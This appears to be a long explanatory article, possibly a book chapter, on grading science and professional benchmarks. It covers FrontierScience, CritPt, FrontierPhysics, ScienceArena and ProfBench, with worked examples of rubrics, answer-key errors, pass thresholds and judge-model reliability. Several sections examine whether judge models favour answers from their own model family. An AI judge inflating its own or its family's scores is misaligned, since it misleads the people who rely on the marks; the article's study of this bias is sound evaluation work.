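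This kind of selection can also concentrate faulty questions. Suppose 50 of 1,000 draft questions have a wrong answer key, and a model solves 70 percent of the sound questions but never matches a wrong key. Removing the questions it answers correctly would eliminate 665 sound questions and no faulty ones. The remaining set would have 285 sound questions and 50 faulty ones, raising the faulty share from 5 to about 15 percent. Expert review can remove many of the faulty questions, but reviewers have to find more faults per question than they would in an unfiltered set.

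### When two answers are the same

One published Olympiad question concerns two bodies, such as the Earth and the Moon, that orbit their common centre of mass a distance R apart. It asks where a third, very light object could sit on the far side of the first body and keep its position relative to both. The exact answer requires solving a fifth-degree equation, so the question asks for an approximation that drops terms in α² and higher powers, where α is the second body's share of the total mass. The reference answer is x = −R(1 + 5α/12), measured from the centre of mass. For the Earth and Moon, α is about 0.012, so the point is about 1.005R from the centre of mass.

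A marker might see any of these answers:

| Answer | How it compares with the reference answer |
|---|---|
| −(R/12)(12 + 5α) | The same expression, written differently |
| −(R/12)(17 − 5β), where β = 1 − α | Always equal, but the question asked for an answer in R and α |
| −R(1 + α)^(5/12) | Equal to first order, but the terms in α² differ |
| R(1 − 7α/12) from the first body | The same point, measured from a different place |

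The first answer is clearly correct. Grading the others requires deciding how strictly to apply the instructions. A program could substitute a number for α and compare the results, but someone would have to choose the number. At α = 0.1, the third answer gives 1.0405R and the reference answer gives 1.0417R, so the program would probably reject the third answer. At α = 0.001, the two agree to six decimal places, so the program would probably accept it.

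FrontierScience uses GPT-5 for this equivalence check, with instructions to accept equivalent expressions, different units and small rounding differences, such as 6.69 for 6.7. GPT-5 gives no marks for correct steps, although the real physics and chemistry olympiads do.

There is some evidence that language models are better than simple programs at marking short answers. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists at Yale and elsewhere checked the marking of six other physics benchmarks. One question asks for the tension in a rope around three balls that support a fourth, each of weight P. The reference answer was √6P/18. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered P/(3√6), which is equal (both are about 0.136P), but the benchmark's program, which compares the structure of expressions, gave it zero. Of the 56 failures the physicists checked on that benchmark,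 40 were correct answers that the program had rejected. On another benchmark, whose marking program has help from a language model, only 3 of the 22 failures they checked were correct answers.

### A plasma problem marked mostly by equations

The published physics example from the Research track concerns waves in a plasma, a gas of charged particles. The plasma is in a magnetic field, and its electrons have different temperatures along the field and across it. The problem asks how the frequency of waves travelling across the field depends on their wavelength, and what happens to this relationship when the plasma is cold. The rubric includes these items:

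| Points | What the answer must do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Keep only the first two terms of an infinite sum |
| 1 | Give the formula for the wave frequency at any temperature |
| 1 | Simplify that formula for a cold plasma |
| 1 | Give the first correction for temperature |
| 1.5 | Derive how uneven the temperatures must be for the waves to become unstable |
| 0.5 | Recognise that a negative imaginary part in the plasma's response makes waves grow |

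For all but the first and last of these items, the rubric states the equation or inequality that the answer must contain, so a marker can compare it with the model's result much as they would for an Olympiad answer. The first and last items are simple facts about the derivation, so physicists should rarely disagree about them either.

Grading the chemistry example in the same track requires more judgment. An answer earns a point on one item for explaining why a flat polymer backbone conducts electricity well, but only if it explicitly links flatness to charge movement both along a chain and between chains. Two chemists could disagree about whether a sentence makes that link explicitly. Research problems in physics may therefore be closer to objective questions than those in chemistry, though all of them have rubrics.

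Having an equation in the rubric doesn't guarantee that the equation is right. The item for the cold plasma appears to contain a slip. Write f for the wave frequency divided by the rate at which electrons circle the magnetic field, and p for the square of the plasma's natural frequency divided by the square of that same rate. At zero temperature, the rubric's formula becomes:

f² = ½ [5 + p ± √(9 − 6p + 4p²)]

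The rubric's general formula gives p², not 4p², as the last term under the square root. The root is then 3 − p, and the lower solution is f² = 1 + p, the textbook result for a cold plasma. The rubric's item on the temperature correction also gives 1 + p at zero temperature. For p = 1, the correct value of f² is 2, but the formula in the cold-plasma item gives about 1.68.

The grading instructions for this track require GPT-5 to treat the rubric as the gold standard, even if the rubric seems wrong. If GPT-5 followed them carefully here, it would deduct a point from a model that had done the algebra correctly, but it might overlook the difference and award the point.

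The items are also less independent than OpenAI's guidelines require. The cold-plasma formula and the temperature correction both follow from the general formula, so a model could lose 3 points for one early mistake. It might still earn the cold-plasma point by remembering the textbook result.

### Seven points out of ten

An answer passes if it earns at least 7 of the 10 points, and a model's Research score is the percentage of its answers that pass. Two models with the same average mark can therefore have very different scores. For example, a model that always earns 6.5 points scores 0%, while one that earns 10 points half the time and 3 points the other half has the same average but scores 50%.

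Results for real models show a milder form of this effect. *Apodex 1.1* (2026), a technical report on a system of AI agents, gives the average mark and the pass rate for two versions of the system. A single agent averaged 6.7 points and passed 55.0 percent of the problems, while a team of agents averaged 6.9 points and passed 63.3 percent. The average mark rose by only 0.2 points, but the pass rate rose by 8.3 percentage points, equivalent to five more problems out of 60.

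The pass mark also makes small marking differences more important. In its guidelines, OpenAI told writers to make sure that human and model marks differed by no more than half a point in total. That would be close agreement for an average mark, but it can change whether an answer passes, for example if a physicist gives it 7 points and GPT-5 gives it 6.5.

A pass mark is defensible, because a research derivation that is 60 percent complete may be of little use. However, an answer can lose any 3 points and still pass. In the plasma problem, it could omit the condition for instability, which is worth more than any other item in the table. Publishing the average mark alongside the pass rate would make the results easier to interpret. Wang and colleagues mention average marks and different pass marks as options.

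### Scores at launch and since

When OpenAI launched FrontierScience in December 2025, GPT-5.2 had the best results, with 77 percent on the Olympiad track and 25 percent on the Research track. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 76 percent on the Olympiad track. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 71 percent on Olympiad and 18 percent on Research, and the older GPT-4o scored 12 percent and less than 1 percent, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 tops OpenAI's new FrontierScience test but struggles with real research problems*.

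As in LHMKE, the two kinds of question differ in level as well as format, so the scores don't show how much harder open questions are. A lower pass mark would also have raised the 25 percent score for the same answers.

Research scores had risen considerably by August 2026. These figures are from *Apodex 1.1*:

| System | Research problems passed |
|---|---|
| Apodex 1.1, team of agents | 63.3% |
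| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 55.0% |
| Seed2.1-Deep-Think (ByteDance) | 40.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 33.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.0% |

The table predates GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and the systems did not all work under the same conditions. The Apodex agents could use tools, while OpenAI's launch tests didn't allow browsing. Selecting problems that OpenAI's models had failed may also have lowered GPT-5.5's score.

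Small models have also improved on FrontierScience. In *PHYRD*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) raised the score of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model from 61 to 72 percent by training it on automatically generated physics problems. These scores are presumably from the Olympiad track, where less than a year earlier GPT-5.2 had scored 77 percent.

### GPT-5 as judge and contestant

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a rubric is less objective than an equivalence check and depends on the judge model's abilities. They say that model and human marks did not differ meaningfully, but they give no kappa or similar measure, so readers can't compare the judge's reliability with that of the judges for LEXam or HealthBench.

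The benchmark also has no human baseline, so it is unclear how many points a good physicist would earn. Wang and colleagues left a baseline to future work, partly because suitable people may be hard to find for such specialised problems. Like a physician marked on HealthBench's criteria, a plasma physicist might lose points for leaving out something a colleague would take for granted, such as the general formula behind the cold-plasma result.

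GPT-5 marked every model's answers, including its own. On the Research track it tied with GPT-5.2 for first place and beat the newer GPT-5.1, which got about 19 percent. OpenAI called this surprising. It could happen if the judge preferred its own answers, but not if it simply preferred OpenAI's models, because GPT-5.1 is one of them. The equations in the physics rubrics should limit any favouritism, but two thirds of the Research problems are in other subjects, where more of the criteria require judgment.

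Later results from *OpenProblemBench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) give more reason for concern. Models attempted 82 unsolved problems in mathematics and theoretical physics. These problems have no answer key, so four judge models independently decided whether each submission solved its problem.

| Model that wrote the solutions | Solved, according to GPT-5.6 Sol | Solved, according to the other three judges |
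|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 18.3% | 11.0 to 15.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.5% | 6.1 to 7.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 3.7% | 6.1 to 8.5% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2.4% | 7.3 to 8.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1.2% | 6.1 to 7.3% |

Of the four judges, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the highest scores to the two OpenAI models and the lowest to the other three. It also gave the lowest scores to the two smaller models that Li and colleagues tested. GPT-5.6 Sol could be biased towards OpenAI models, or it could be better at finding gaps in weak proofs. The numbers are small, since one problem is 1.2 percent of the total. All four judges ranked GPT-6 Astra first, so the choice of judge changed its score but not its rank.

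### When the answer key is wrong

The experts who write answer keys also make mistakes. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations from specialists in fields ranging from fluid flow to black holes. A leading expert could do a typical one in about a day or less. Unlike OpenAI, they kept questions that models could solve. GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and run code, got 49 of the 50 final answers right, for an average of less than $3 per problem. Claude Opus 5.5 got 46 right.

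GPT-6 Astra's score was lower at first because Chandra and colleagues had marked several more of its answers wrong. When they consulted the specialists who had contributed those problems, they found subtle errors in the specialists' solutions, and every corrected solution agreed with GPT-6 Astra's answer. On a test of 50 problems, each such error lowers a model's score by 2 percentage points.

If only apparent failures were rechecked, the corrections could only raise the score. Any errors left in the answer key probably didn't help GPT-6 Astra much, because the answers are hard-to-guess numbers and a wrong answer would rarely match a wrong key by chance. But the model and the specialist could have made the same mistake, which is more likely because some specialists used AI tools to work out their own solutions.

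Chandra and colleagues avoided using a judge model because they thought it would be another source of error. Instead, they changed questions whose answers were expressions so that the answers were numbers. For example, one specialist's question asked for the rate at which axions, hypothetical light particles, turn into photons inside a solid. The team added values for the physical quantities and asked for the rate at two axion masses, so marking only required comparing numbers. They generally supplied values for irrelevant quantities too, so the model still had to work out which ones mattered.

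This method still depends on the question's wording. After the final runs, Chandra and colleagues found that two questions did not specify a convention, and they extended the answer key to accept the models' choices. GPT-6 Astra missed only one problem, which none of the five models solved. That problem did not convert well to a numerical answer. It asks for a differential equation that would produce a given curve, and the intended solution depends on a loose reading of the question.

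Mistakes in the materials are common in other physics benchmarks too. Ansari and colleagues' reviewers examined 308 errors across the six benchmarks, which didn't include FrontierScience. They attributed 194 to a flawed question or reference answer, 95 to a grader that had rejected a correct answer, and only 19 to the model. The low last figure doesn't mean that models are almost never wrong, because for four of the benchmarks the reviewers looked only at questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently failed on every attempt, and flawed questions are especially likely to end up in that group.

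### CritPt: checkpoints with their own answers

CritPt, a set of about 70 unpublished research-level problems, gives another way to examine a model's intermediate steps. *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (2025) compares each problem to one that a mentor might set for a junior researcher. CritPt also has checkpoints, which are smaller questions with their own checkable answers.

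In the plasma problem, one checkpoint could ask for the general formula and another for the frequency in a cold plasma. Checkpoints ask for each result explicitly, whereas a judge using a rubric has to find the results in one long answer, and a model may lose points because it never wrote one of them down. But checkpoints reveal part of the route to the solution, and choosing a route is one of the harder parts of research. They also can't assess an explanation. Wang and colleagues gave up the benefits of fully verifiable checkpoints so that FrontierScience could include more open-ended work.

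CritPt's main score counts only complete problems, and it seems to have greatly understated what models could do. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, reported 32.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol on 70 problems. Ansari and colleagues' physicists examined 56 of them, fixed unclear wording and wrote their own solutions because they had no access to the official ones. The model then scored 87.5 percent on the 54 problems they kept.

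One of the repaired problems asks for the lowest energy of a magnetic material in a well-known theoretical model. The original wording left unclear whether the energy formula uses the electrons' spins or the Pauli matrices, whose values are twice as large. Each term multiplies two of these quantities, so the two conventions give energies that differ by a factor of four, and a physicist could miss the reference answer despite doing everything else correctly.

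But unclear wording explains only a small part of the gap. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6 percent on the 56 problems with their original wording when Ansari and colleagues used their own solutions and marking. Omitting 14 problems can't explain the gap either. Even if the model had failed all 14 in the original test, it would have scored only about 40 percent on the other 56. Ansari and colleagues attribute most of the difference to how the answers were evaluated. Differences in the tools available to the model may also have contributed.

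### FrontierPhysics: criteria that an answer must meet

FrontierPhysics (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026), released in November 2026, has much longer tasks. 42 physicists based its 56 tasks on their own research projects. An AI agent gets a short brief like one a supervisor might give at the start of a project. It has to review the literature, choose a method, do the research, and produce both numerical results and a scientific paper.

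A program checks the numerical results against reference values. A judge model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then marks the paper with a rubric written by the physicist who contributed the task, together with general criteria that apply to every task. The judge can also inspect the agent's code and files, which helps it detect invented results. Some criteria, called blockers, are essential for the work to be scientifically valid, and the judge marks each one as passed or failed. The judge marks the others from 0 to 2, and each has a weight from 1 to 10. If the numerical results are correct and the paper passes every blocker, the score is:

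score = 100 × (sum of each weight × its mark) / (2 × sum of the weights)

A paper that fails any blocking criterion scores zero, however well written it is. Suppose a paper passes every blocker and has three other criteria with weights of 10, 6 and 4, for which the judge gives marks of 2, 1 and 0 out of 2. Its score is 100 × (20 + 6 + 0)/40, or 65. In FrontierScience and HealthBench, by contrast, an answer can make up for a serious error by earning enough points elsewhere.

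Each model made 168 attempts, three per task, and none passed more than 46 (27 percent). You et al. reviewed GPT-6 Astra's attempts by hand and found that its main weaknesses were insufficiently rigorous reasoning and a lack of expert intuition, more than gaps in its knowledge of physics.

Blockers make each verdict more important. If a task had five blockers and the judge wrongly failed a sound paper on each one 5 percent of the time, independently, about 23 percent of sound papers would fail. Under a weighted rubric, the same mistakes would usually take off only a few points. You and colleagues tested how much the choice of judge mattered by having Claude Opus 5.5 re-mark papers from the first round. It agreed with GPT-5.6 Sol on whether to pass or fail almost all of GPT-6 Astra's papers, but was more lenient towards papers by other Claude models.

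## Physics and chemistry olympiads: marking the steps as well as the answer

Real science olympiads give marks for correct steps, unlike the short-answer Olympiad track of OpenAI's FrontierScience. *ScienceArena* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on thirteen olympiad exams: seven in physics, five in chemistry and one in biology. The biology exam is objective, and a program marks it against the official key. In physics and chemistry, a judge model marks the answers using official marking schemes that give credit for correct steps.

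*Cox's Timepiece*, a problem from the 2025 International Physics Olympiad, shows how small the steps can be. It concerns an eighteenth-century clock powered by changes in air pressure, which move mercury between two hanging vessels and so pull a sliding weight from side to side. In one part, worth one point, contestants work out how strong friction must be to keep the weight still.

| Points | What the contestant must do |
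|---|---|
| 0.1 | Introduce lengths that locate the mercury surfaces |
| 0.1 | Express the change in the amount of mercury in one vessel |
| 0.2 | Use the fact that the total amount of mercury is constant |
| 0.2 | Relate the air pressure to the difference in height |
| 0.1 | Write down the friction force that balances the pull |
| 0.1 | Apply the condition for the weight not to slip |
| 0.2 | Obtain the threshold |

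A contestant who gets everything right except the final threshold earns 0.8.

### From a marking scheme to a judge's input

The official materials are PDFs full of equations, graphs and drawings of molecules. Zhao and colleagues used models to convert them to text, including descriptions of the figures, and split each problem into its parts. Former olympiad medallists then checked the wording, figures, answers and point totals.

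The judge model receives one part at a time, with the official answer, the detailed solution, the rubric, the maximum mark and the response. It returns a mark for each criterion, with evidence and reasons for any deductions. A program then checks the arithmetic and corrects impossible marks, such as 0.3 on a criterion worth 0.2. For the four exams held in 2026, the judge also receives the original pages where available. For these exams, the program rejects a faulty verdict and reruns the judge instead of correcting the verdict.

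In *HiPhO*, an earlier physics benchmark, Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) also used official marking schemes, but they had a judge mark both the final answer and the steps, and kept the higher mark. A correct answer with bad reasoning therefore gets full marks. Under *Marking*, a set of general rules for physics olympiad examiners, a correct answer with completely wrong working gets no marks.

### A sign error in the first step

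In a long problem, one early mistake can make every later number wrong. Examiners often carry the error forward, which means they deduct marks where the mistake occurs, then mark the later steps as if the wrong result were correct.

Suppose a question asks for the speed of a block after it slides from rest down 5 metres of a 30-degree slope with a coefficient of friction of 0.2. Friction acts up the slope, so the acceleration is 9.8 × (sin 30° − 0.2 × cos 30°) = 3.2 m/s², and the speed is √(2 × 3.2 × 5) = 5.7 m/s. A candidate who writes a plus sign instead of the minus but makes no other mistake gets an acceleration of 6.6 m/s² and a speed of 8.1 m/s.

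| Step | Points available | Without carrying forward | Carrying the error forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force equation, with friction acting up the slope | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Size of the friction force | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Acceleration of 3.2 m/s² | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Formula for speed from acceleration and distance | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Speed of 5.7 m/s | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Total | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Even examiners who agree with the principle could give different marks. Under the rules in *Marking*, examiners deduct only 0.1 for a minor mathematical mistake. An examiner who took the plus sign for a slip in the algebra could deduct that and another 0.1 for the wrong acceleration, giving 0.8. Under the same rules, examiners don't carry forward a number that is "ridiculously wrong", such as one of the wrong order of magnitude. The candidate's speed of 8.1 m/s has the right order of magnitude, but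 the block would reach only 7.0 m/s without friction, so a strict examiner might call the answer absurd and give 0.4.

ScienceArena instructs its judge to carry an error forward only if the candidate committed to a definite, coherent intermediate result and the later reasoning follows from it. It is unclear whether a result in which friction speeds up a block counts as coherent. *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026) describes a disagreement of this kind. Gemini 2.5 Flash treated a wrong substitution as a minor numerical error and gave the answer 4 out of 5. The human marker gave it 1, reasoning that the substitution invalidated both the field strength and the resulting acceleration.

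Chemistry examiners settle more of these cases in advance. In one problem, the International Chemistry Olympiad's *Theory Marking Scheme* (2025) lets students carry a wrong molecule into the next reaction, but caps the mark at 6 out of 10 if the new structure doesn't match the formula. In another, it doesn't let them carry the error forward, because they could work out the right arrangement of atoms from the finished drug molecule. A judge given only the general principle of carrying errors forward would be too generous in both cases.

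### Ten exam papers and two judges

To check the judge models, Zhao and colleagues had olympiad gold medallists mark five models' answers to the 2025 international physics and chemistry exams. Two judge models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then marked the same answers. Both came within one point of the experts' total on each of the ten papers, out of 30 points in physics and 60 in chemistry.

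The two experts in each subject marked jointly and gave one score, so there is no figure for how often they would have disagreed. The judges reached this level of agreement with the experts only after Zhao and colleagues had added expert explanations to their input, required separate marks for each criterion, and written rules for known trouble spots, such as chemistry answers that look alike. The medallists marked no other exam papers, so it is unclear how well the judges would do on an exam not used to adjust them. LEXam likewise chose its judges using the same answers on which it reported their success.

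The judges' totals also agree with the experts' more closely than their marks for individual parts do. In physics, the judges differed from the experts by an average of nearly 0.07 points per part. Over 40 parts that adds up to about 2.7 points per paper, so marks that were too high must have partly cancelled marks that were too low. In chemistry, Gemini 3.5 Flash was off by an average of 13.8 percent of a part's marks and Gemini 3.1 Pro by 7.5 percent, a difference that the one-point margin doesn't show. Zhao and colleagues chose Gemini 3.5 Flash to mark the 2026 exams.

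A much larger study found the same pattern in students' work. Pathak, Tiwary and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale AI grading of handwritten physics assessments*, had GPT-5.5 mark 520 handwritten papers, most of them from two stages of the Indian physics olympiad. Its totals correlated with the official ones at 0.91 to 0.97, and its top five students in the final selection were the five the examiners had picked for the national team. But where examiners had given partial credit for a part of a question, GPT-5.5 gave exactly the same mark only 32.8 percent of the time, up from 24.6 percent in a first round of marking, after which the researchers revised its instructions. Carried-forward errors were one recurring cause of disagreement.

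Unclear rubrics contributed to the grading errors. One rubric gave half a point for the correct shape of a thermodynamic diagram but didn't describe the shape, and GPT-5.5 accepted curves that bent the wrong way even though it had the official drawing. When Pathak and colleagues added a description of the curvature, GPT-5.5 stopped accepting the wrong curves in the cases they had identified.

People also find partial credit hard to assign. Pathak and colleagues cite a study in which four instructors marked 20 physics answers. Their agreement was measured by the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when graders give identical marks and close to 0 when their marks barely distinguish one answer from another. With a broad rubric, it was 0.88 for all the answers but 0.28 for the middling ones. A checklist raised the second figure to 0.89. This statistic is always lower when answers are similar in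 quality, but the checklist result shows that most of the disagreement was avoidable. If olympiad medallists marking separately with detailed official schemes agreed about as well, ScienceArena's joint marking would conceal little disagreement.

### What one point can change

Zhao and colleagues put the gold medal line for the 2025 physics exam at 23.4 points out of 30. The medallists gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 24.1. A judge could give the same answers 23.2, still within the one-point margin, and the model would get silver instead of gold. In chemistry the model's lead was even smaller, at 36.7 against a line of 36.6.

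One point also matters to human contestants. IChO's *Protocol of the Scientific Committee on the Final Results* (2026) shows that nine of the 363 contestants finished within a point of the gold cutoff on a 100-point scale, and that 0.40 points separated the lowest gold medallist from the highest silver medallist.

For the models, though, the position of ScienceArena's line matters more than the judge's error. The real physics olympiad awards medals on a total of 50 points, 20 of them for experiments that a language model can't do. Physics Today's *France hosts 55th International Physics Olympiad* (2025) reports 37 gold medals that year. *Physics Supernova* (2025) gives the lowest theory score among those 37 students as 19.4 and the median as 22.8. More than half of them would therefore have missed ScienceArena's line, which may be an average of the gold medallists' scores rather than the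 minimum.

Yu and colleagues put the gold-medal line for the same exam at 19.7. GPT-5 (21.8) and the Chinese model GLM 4.5 (21.2) would both win gold by that line, while ScienceArena counts them as silver. If the line is instead based on the 37 best theory scores, regardless of which medals those contestants won, it is 20.8, and both models still win gold.

Later models scored high enough to make most of this irrelevant. The table shows four of the fourteen models in ScienceArena's main results. GPT-5.5's 2026 chemistry score is calculated from its average over that year's exams.

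| Model | Physics 2025 (of 30) | Physics 2026 (of 30) | Chemistry 2025 (of 60) | Chemistry 2026 (of 60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.45 | 29.75 | 48.95 | 54.18 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 26.41 | 29.75 | 47.98 | 54.91 |
| GPT-5.5 | 22.08 | 29.75 | 35.77 | about 55.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22.29 | 26.05 | 44.49 | 45.99 |

Even an imprecise judge can show that a model with 54 points in chemistry is at gold level, because the lowest theory score among the 2026 gold medallists was 32.36. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) reports full marks on the 2025 physics exam. The training data for some of the later models may have included the 2025 problems and solutions, since the organisers had already published them.

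The judge's margin still matters when comparing the top scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 29.45 in physics is 0.25 points above the best human theory score of 2025, a difference well within that margin. In chemistry, the best human score in 2026 was 56.15, about a point above the best model's. Six of the fourteen models scored exactly 29.75 on the 2026 physics exam, so it can no longer distinguish between them.

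### Asking for one part at a time

Olympiad problems have many linked parts. A researcher can give a model the whole problem and ask for one complete solution, or ask for each part in turn while keeping the earlier questions and answers in the conversation. Zhao and colleagues compared the two methods with four models on four exams, and asking part by part gave the higher score in all 16 comparisons. The average gain was about 9 percent of the available marks. These are the results for the two international exams:

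| Model | Physics, all at once | Physics, part by part | Chemistry, all at once | Chemistry, part by part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.19 | 27.30 | 42.02 | 46.45 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22.84 | 25.67 | 45.52 | 48.43 |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.80 | 25.63 | 33.52 | 33.98 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.90 | 22.73 | 31.15 | 41.68 |

Only Gemini 3.1 Pro passes the 23.4-point gold-medal threshold in physics when the models receive the whole problem at once, but three of the four pass when they receive it one part at a time. The smallest gain in physics from splitting the problem was 2.83 points, nearly three times the judge's margin of error.

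Zhao and colleagues attribute the gains to the focused attention that each part receives, but other explanations are possible. A model answering part by part has more room to write, because any length limit applies to each answer separately. It is also less likely to skip a part, and the judge may find it easier to mark a short answer than to search for the right lines in a long solution. The comparison can't separate these causes. The method also doesn't correct early mistakes, since the model's own wrong answer stays in the conversation.

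Repeating a test can change the score as much as changing the method does. GPT-5.5 scored 25.63 points on part-by-part physics in this comparison, which is above the gold line, but 22.08 in the main results, which is below it. In repeated runs on the 2026 physics exam, GPT-5.5 got the same total every time, while Claude Opus 4.7's totals varied by 2.5 points.

### Wrong curves and wrong skeletons

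The medallists also wrote comments on many of the answers. In physics, they often found that GPT-5 had misunderstood the problem even though its algebra was faultless. On one part, it analysed a graph correctly and chose the right curve but read off the wrong point, scoring 0.3 out of 0.5.

GPT-5 did worse on the clock problem, scoring zero on both the friction part and the next, each worth a point. Its solution left out the condition that the changes in the forces from the two vessels must balance, because any mercury that leaves one enters the other. The long derivation was consistent but described a different machine. Marking that carries the error forward doesn't help in such a case, because the later steps no longer answer the question.

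Mistakes in chemistry more often involved a specific molecule. Gemini 2.5 Pro treated a molecular formula as a possible typo, gave the wrong carbon skeleton and got zero for the part. Later in the same problem, the reactions it described were partly reasonable, but three more structures got zero because their skeleton had the wrong arrangement of rings. The official scheme deducts only a point or two for smaller faults in these structures, such as a missing ester group, so nearly all the marks for them depended on the skeleton.

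In chemistry, the scores by topic fit these comments. Models earned 78.4 percent of the marks in physical chemistry, which is mostly calculation, but 34.7 percent in stereochemistry, where the answer depends on how atoms are arranged in space. Chemistry questions with visual content scored 20 points lower than those without. In physics the gap was only 2 points, so misread graphs may have stood out to the graders without losing the models many marks.

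Judges also struggle with structures. The models described molecules in words, and the medallists gave credit only if the description identified a single molecule. Zhao and colleagues tested four judges on 50 such chemistry answers. The most careful judge gave at least half a point too much on 5 of them, and the most lenient did so on 21. They describe all four as close to the experts, which is hard to accept for the most lenient one. A physics judge can often compare an equation with the official one, but a chemistry judge has to work out the molecule from prose and may instead reward a plausible account of the reaction.

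### Gemini models as judges and contestants

Gemini models marked the physics and chemistry answers, and Gemini models also took the top three places across the thirteen exams. Judge models can give higher marks to models from their own family, so the ranking needs independent evidence to support it.

The biology exam used no judge, and the same three Gemini models still came first, with 428 to 431 points out of 453 against 415 for the next best model. The judge on the other exams, Gemini 3.5 Flash, also didn't always put its own family first. On the four exams from 2026, it gave GPT-5.5 an average of 93.3 percent and itself 89.5 percent.

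Zhao and colleagues also had six judges mark the same set of Gemini 3.5 Flash's answers to the 2026 exams. In physics, Gemini 3.5 Flash gave itself 29.75, the highest mark of the six. The others gave it between 27.75 and 29.08, although the two lowest marks came from judges that couldn't see the figures. In chemistry, it gave itself 56.0, but GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all gave it more.

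The physics result could come from favouritism or from general leniency. Leniency would help explain why six models, four of them from other companies, tied at 29.75. Telling the two apart would require the same six judges to mark another company's answers, but in this experiment they marked only Gemini's.

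## Professional tasks marked by rubric in several fields: ProfBench, PRBench and XpertBench

ScienceArena's judge models had more trouble with chemistry answers than with physics answers. Three benchmarks of professional work allow similar comparisons between fields that are further apart. ProfBench covers physics, chemistry, finance and consulting, PRBench covers finance and law, and XpertBench covers seven fields, from engineering to the humanities. Each benchmark uses one method for all its fields. Professionals set tasks from their own work and settle on yes-or-no criteria for each task, and a judge model marks the answers. If the judge does better in one field than another, the field is therefore a more likely cause than the marking scheme.

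### How experts wrote ProfBench's criteria

*ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) contains 80 tasks, 20 in each of four fields, with 2,449 criteria. Of the 38 people who wrote them, about 17 had doctorates and 7 had MBAs. The rest had work experience and other degrees in related subjects.

One expert handled each task from start to finish, which took 10 to 20 hours. They wrote the question and between 15 and 59 criteria, then marked answers from three models (OpenAI's o3, xAI's Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1). This produced 7,347 verdicts. The researchers didn't allow the experts to use language models for any of this work. Reviewers checked every stage and marked 41 percent of the criteria as needing improvement. One physics reviewer objected that several criteria used variables defined only in earlier criteria. Each criterion has to make sense alone, because the judge model sees the answer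 and one criterion but not the question.

The experts weighted each criterion from 1 to 4 and gave it a type. About 63 percent of the criteria test reasoning, 34 percent test whether the answer contains the right information, and 3 percent test style. The types are not very reliable, though. In one physics task, the model must give the ratio of two quantities in a theory of axions as a fraction in lowest terms, and the experts labeled the criterion for calculating the answer, 232/195, as "style".

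That task is really an objective question with a rubric that adds credit for the steps. In a much more open finance task, the model must write an investment memo on how a vaccine fund raised money on capital markets and whether other causes could copy it. To meet one criterion, the memo must state that vaccines are among the most cost-effective health investments. A banker could reasonably leave that out because the reader already knows it.

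### Hard to answer, easy to mark

The table compares the fields. The first column of figures comes from the experts' marks for the three original models, and the second from the judge's marks for GPT-5, the best model in 2025. Wang and colleagues chose OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b as the benchmark's judge.

| Field | Criteria met, three models | GPT-5's score | Judge's macro-F1 against experts |
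|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 40.3% | 49.3 | 0.895 |
| Chemistry | 59.4% | 70.6 | 0.689 |
| Finance | 39.1% | 63.7 | 0.722 |
| Consulting | 56.5% | 80.0 | 0.797 |

GPT-5 scored lowest in physics, where the judge agreed most closely with experts. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which judged about equally well, also agreed with experts most closely in physics, with a macro-F1 of 0.873, compared with 0.702 in chemistry.

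The low figure for chemistry is surprising, because many chemistry criteria look easy to check. One requires a volume of 0.11938 litres, give or take 0.001. The paper's three examples of judge errors all come from chemistry, and they suggest that flaws in the criteria partly explain the low figure.

One criterion requires the answer to identify the formation of an ylide, a reactive phosphorus compound, as a substitution reaction. Chemists usually make this kind of ylide by producing a phosphorus salt through substitution, then using a strong base to remove a proton from the salt. The model's answer described both steps correctly, but the judge gave it no credit because the second step, which forms the ylide, is not a substitution. Wang and colleagues count this as the judge's mistake, but the judge's chemistry was correct and the criterion is loosely worded.

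Another criterion requires a formula for the theoretical amount of hydrazine. The answer used the formula with numbers filled in but never stated its general form. The judge accepted this and the expert didn't, and either verdict seems reasonable. Only the remaining example is a clear error by the judge. The answer named diethyl ether as the main solvent for all its reactions, but the judge looked for the solvent only in the description of one reaction.

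The researchers tested judges on half of the benchmark, so each field's figure comes from only ten tasks. A few badly worded criteria could noticeably lower the result for chemistry.

To measure human agreement, two more people with the same expertise marked 1,127 of the answer-criterion pairs again. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two graders, was 0.912. The paper doesn't break this down by field. The judge's macro-F1 across all fields was 0.787, which is equivalent to a kappa of about 0.57 if the judge and the experts said "met" equally often. The judge therefore agreed with the experts much less than they agreed with one another, which leaves room for a better judge. In HealthBench, the judge agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another.

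Many of the judge's errors cancel out in the totals, which were within 1.3 points of the experts' totals for each of the three original models. But errors of that size can still distort a comparison. Grok 4 trailed o3 by 0.9 points in the experts' marks and by 3.0 points in the judge's.

### Measuring favouritism

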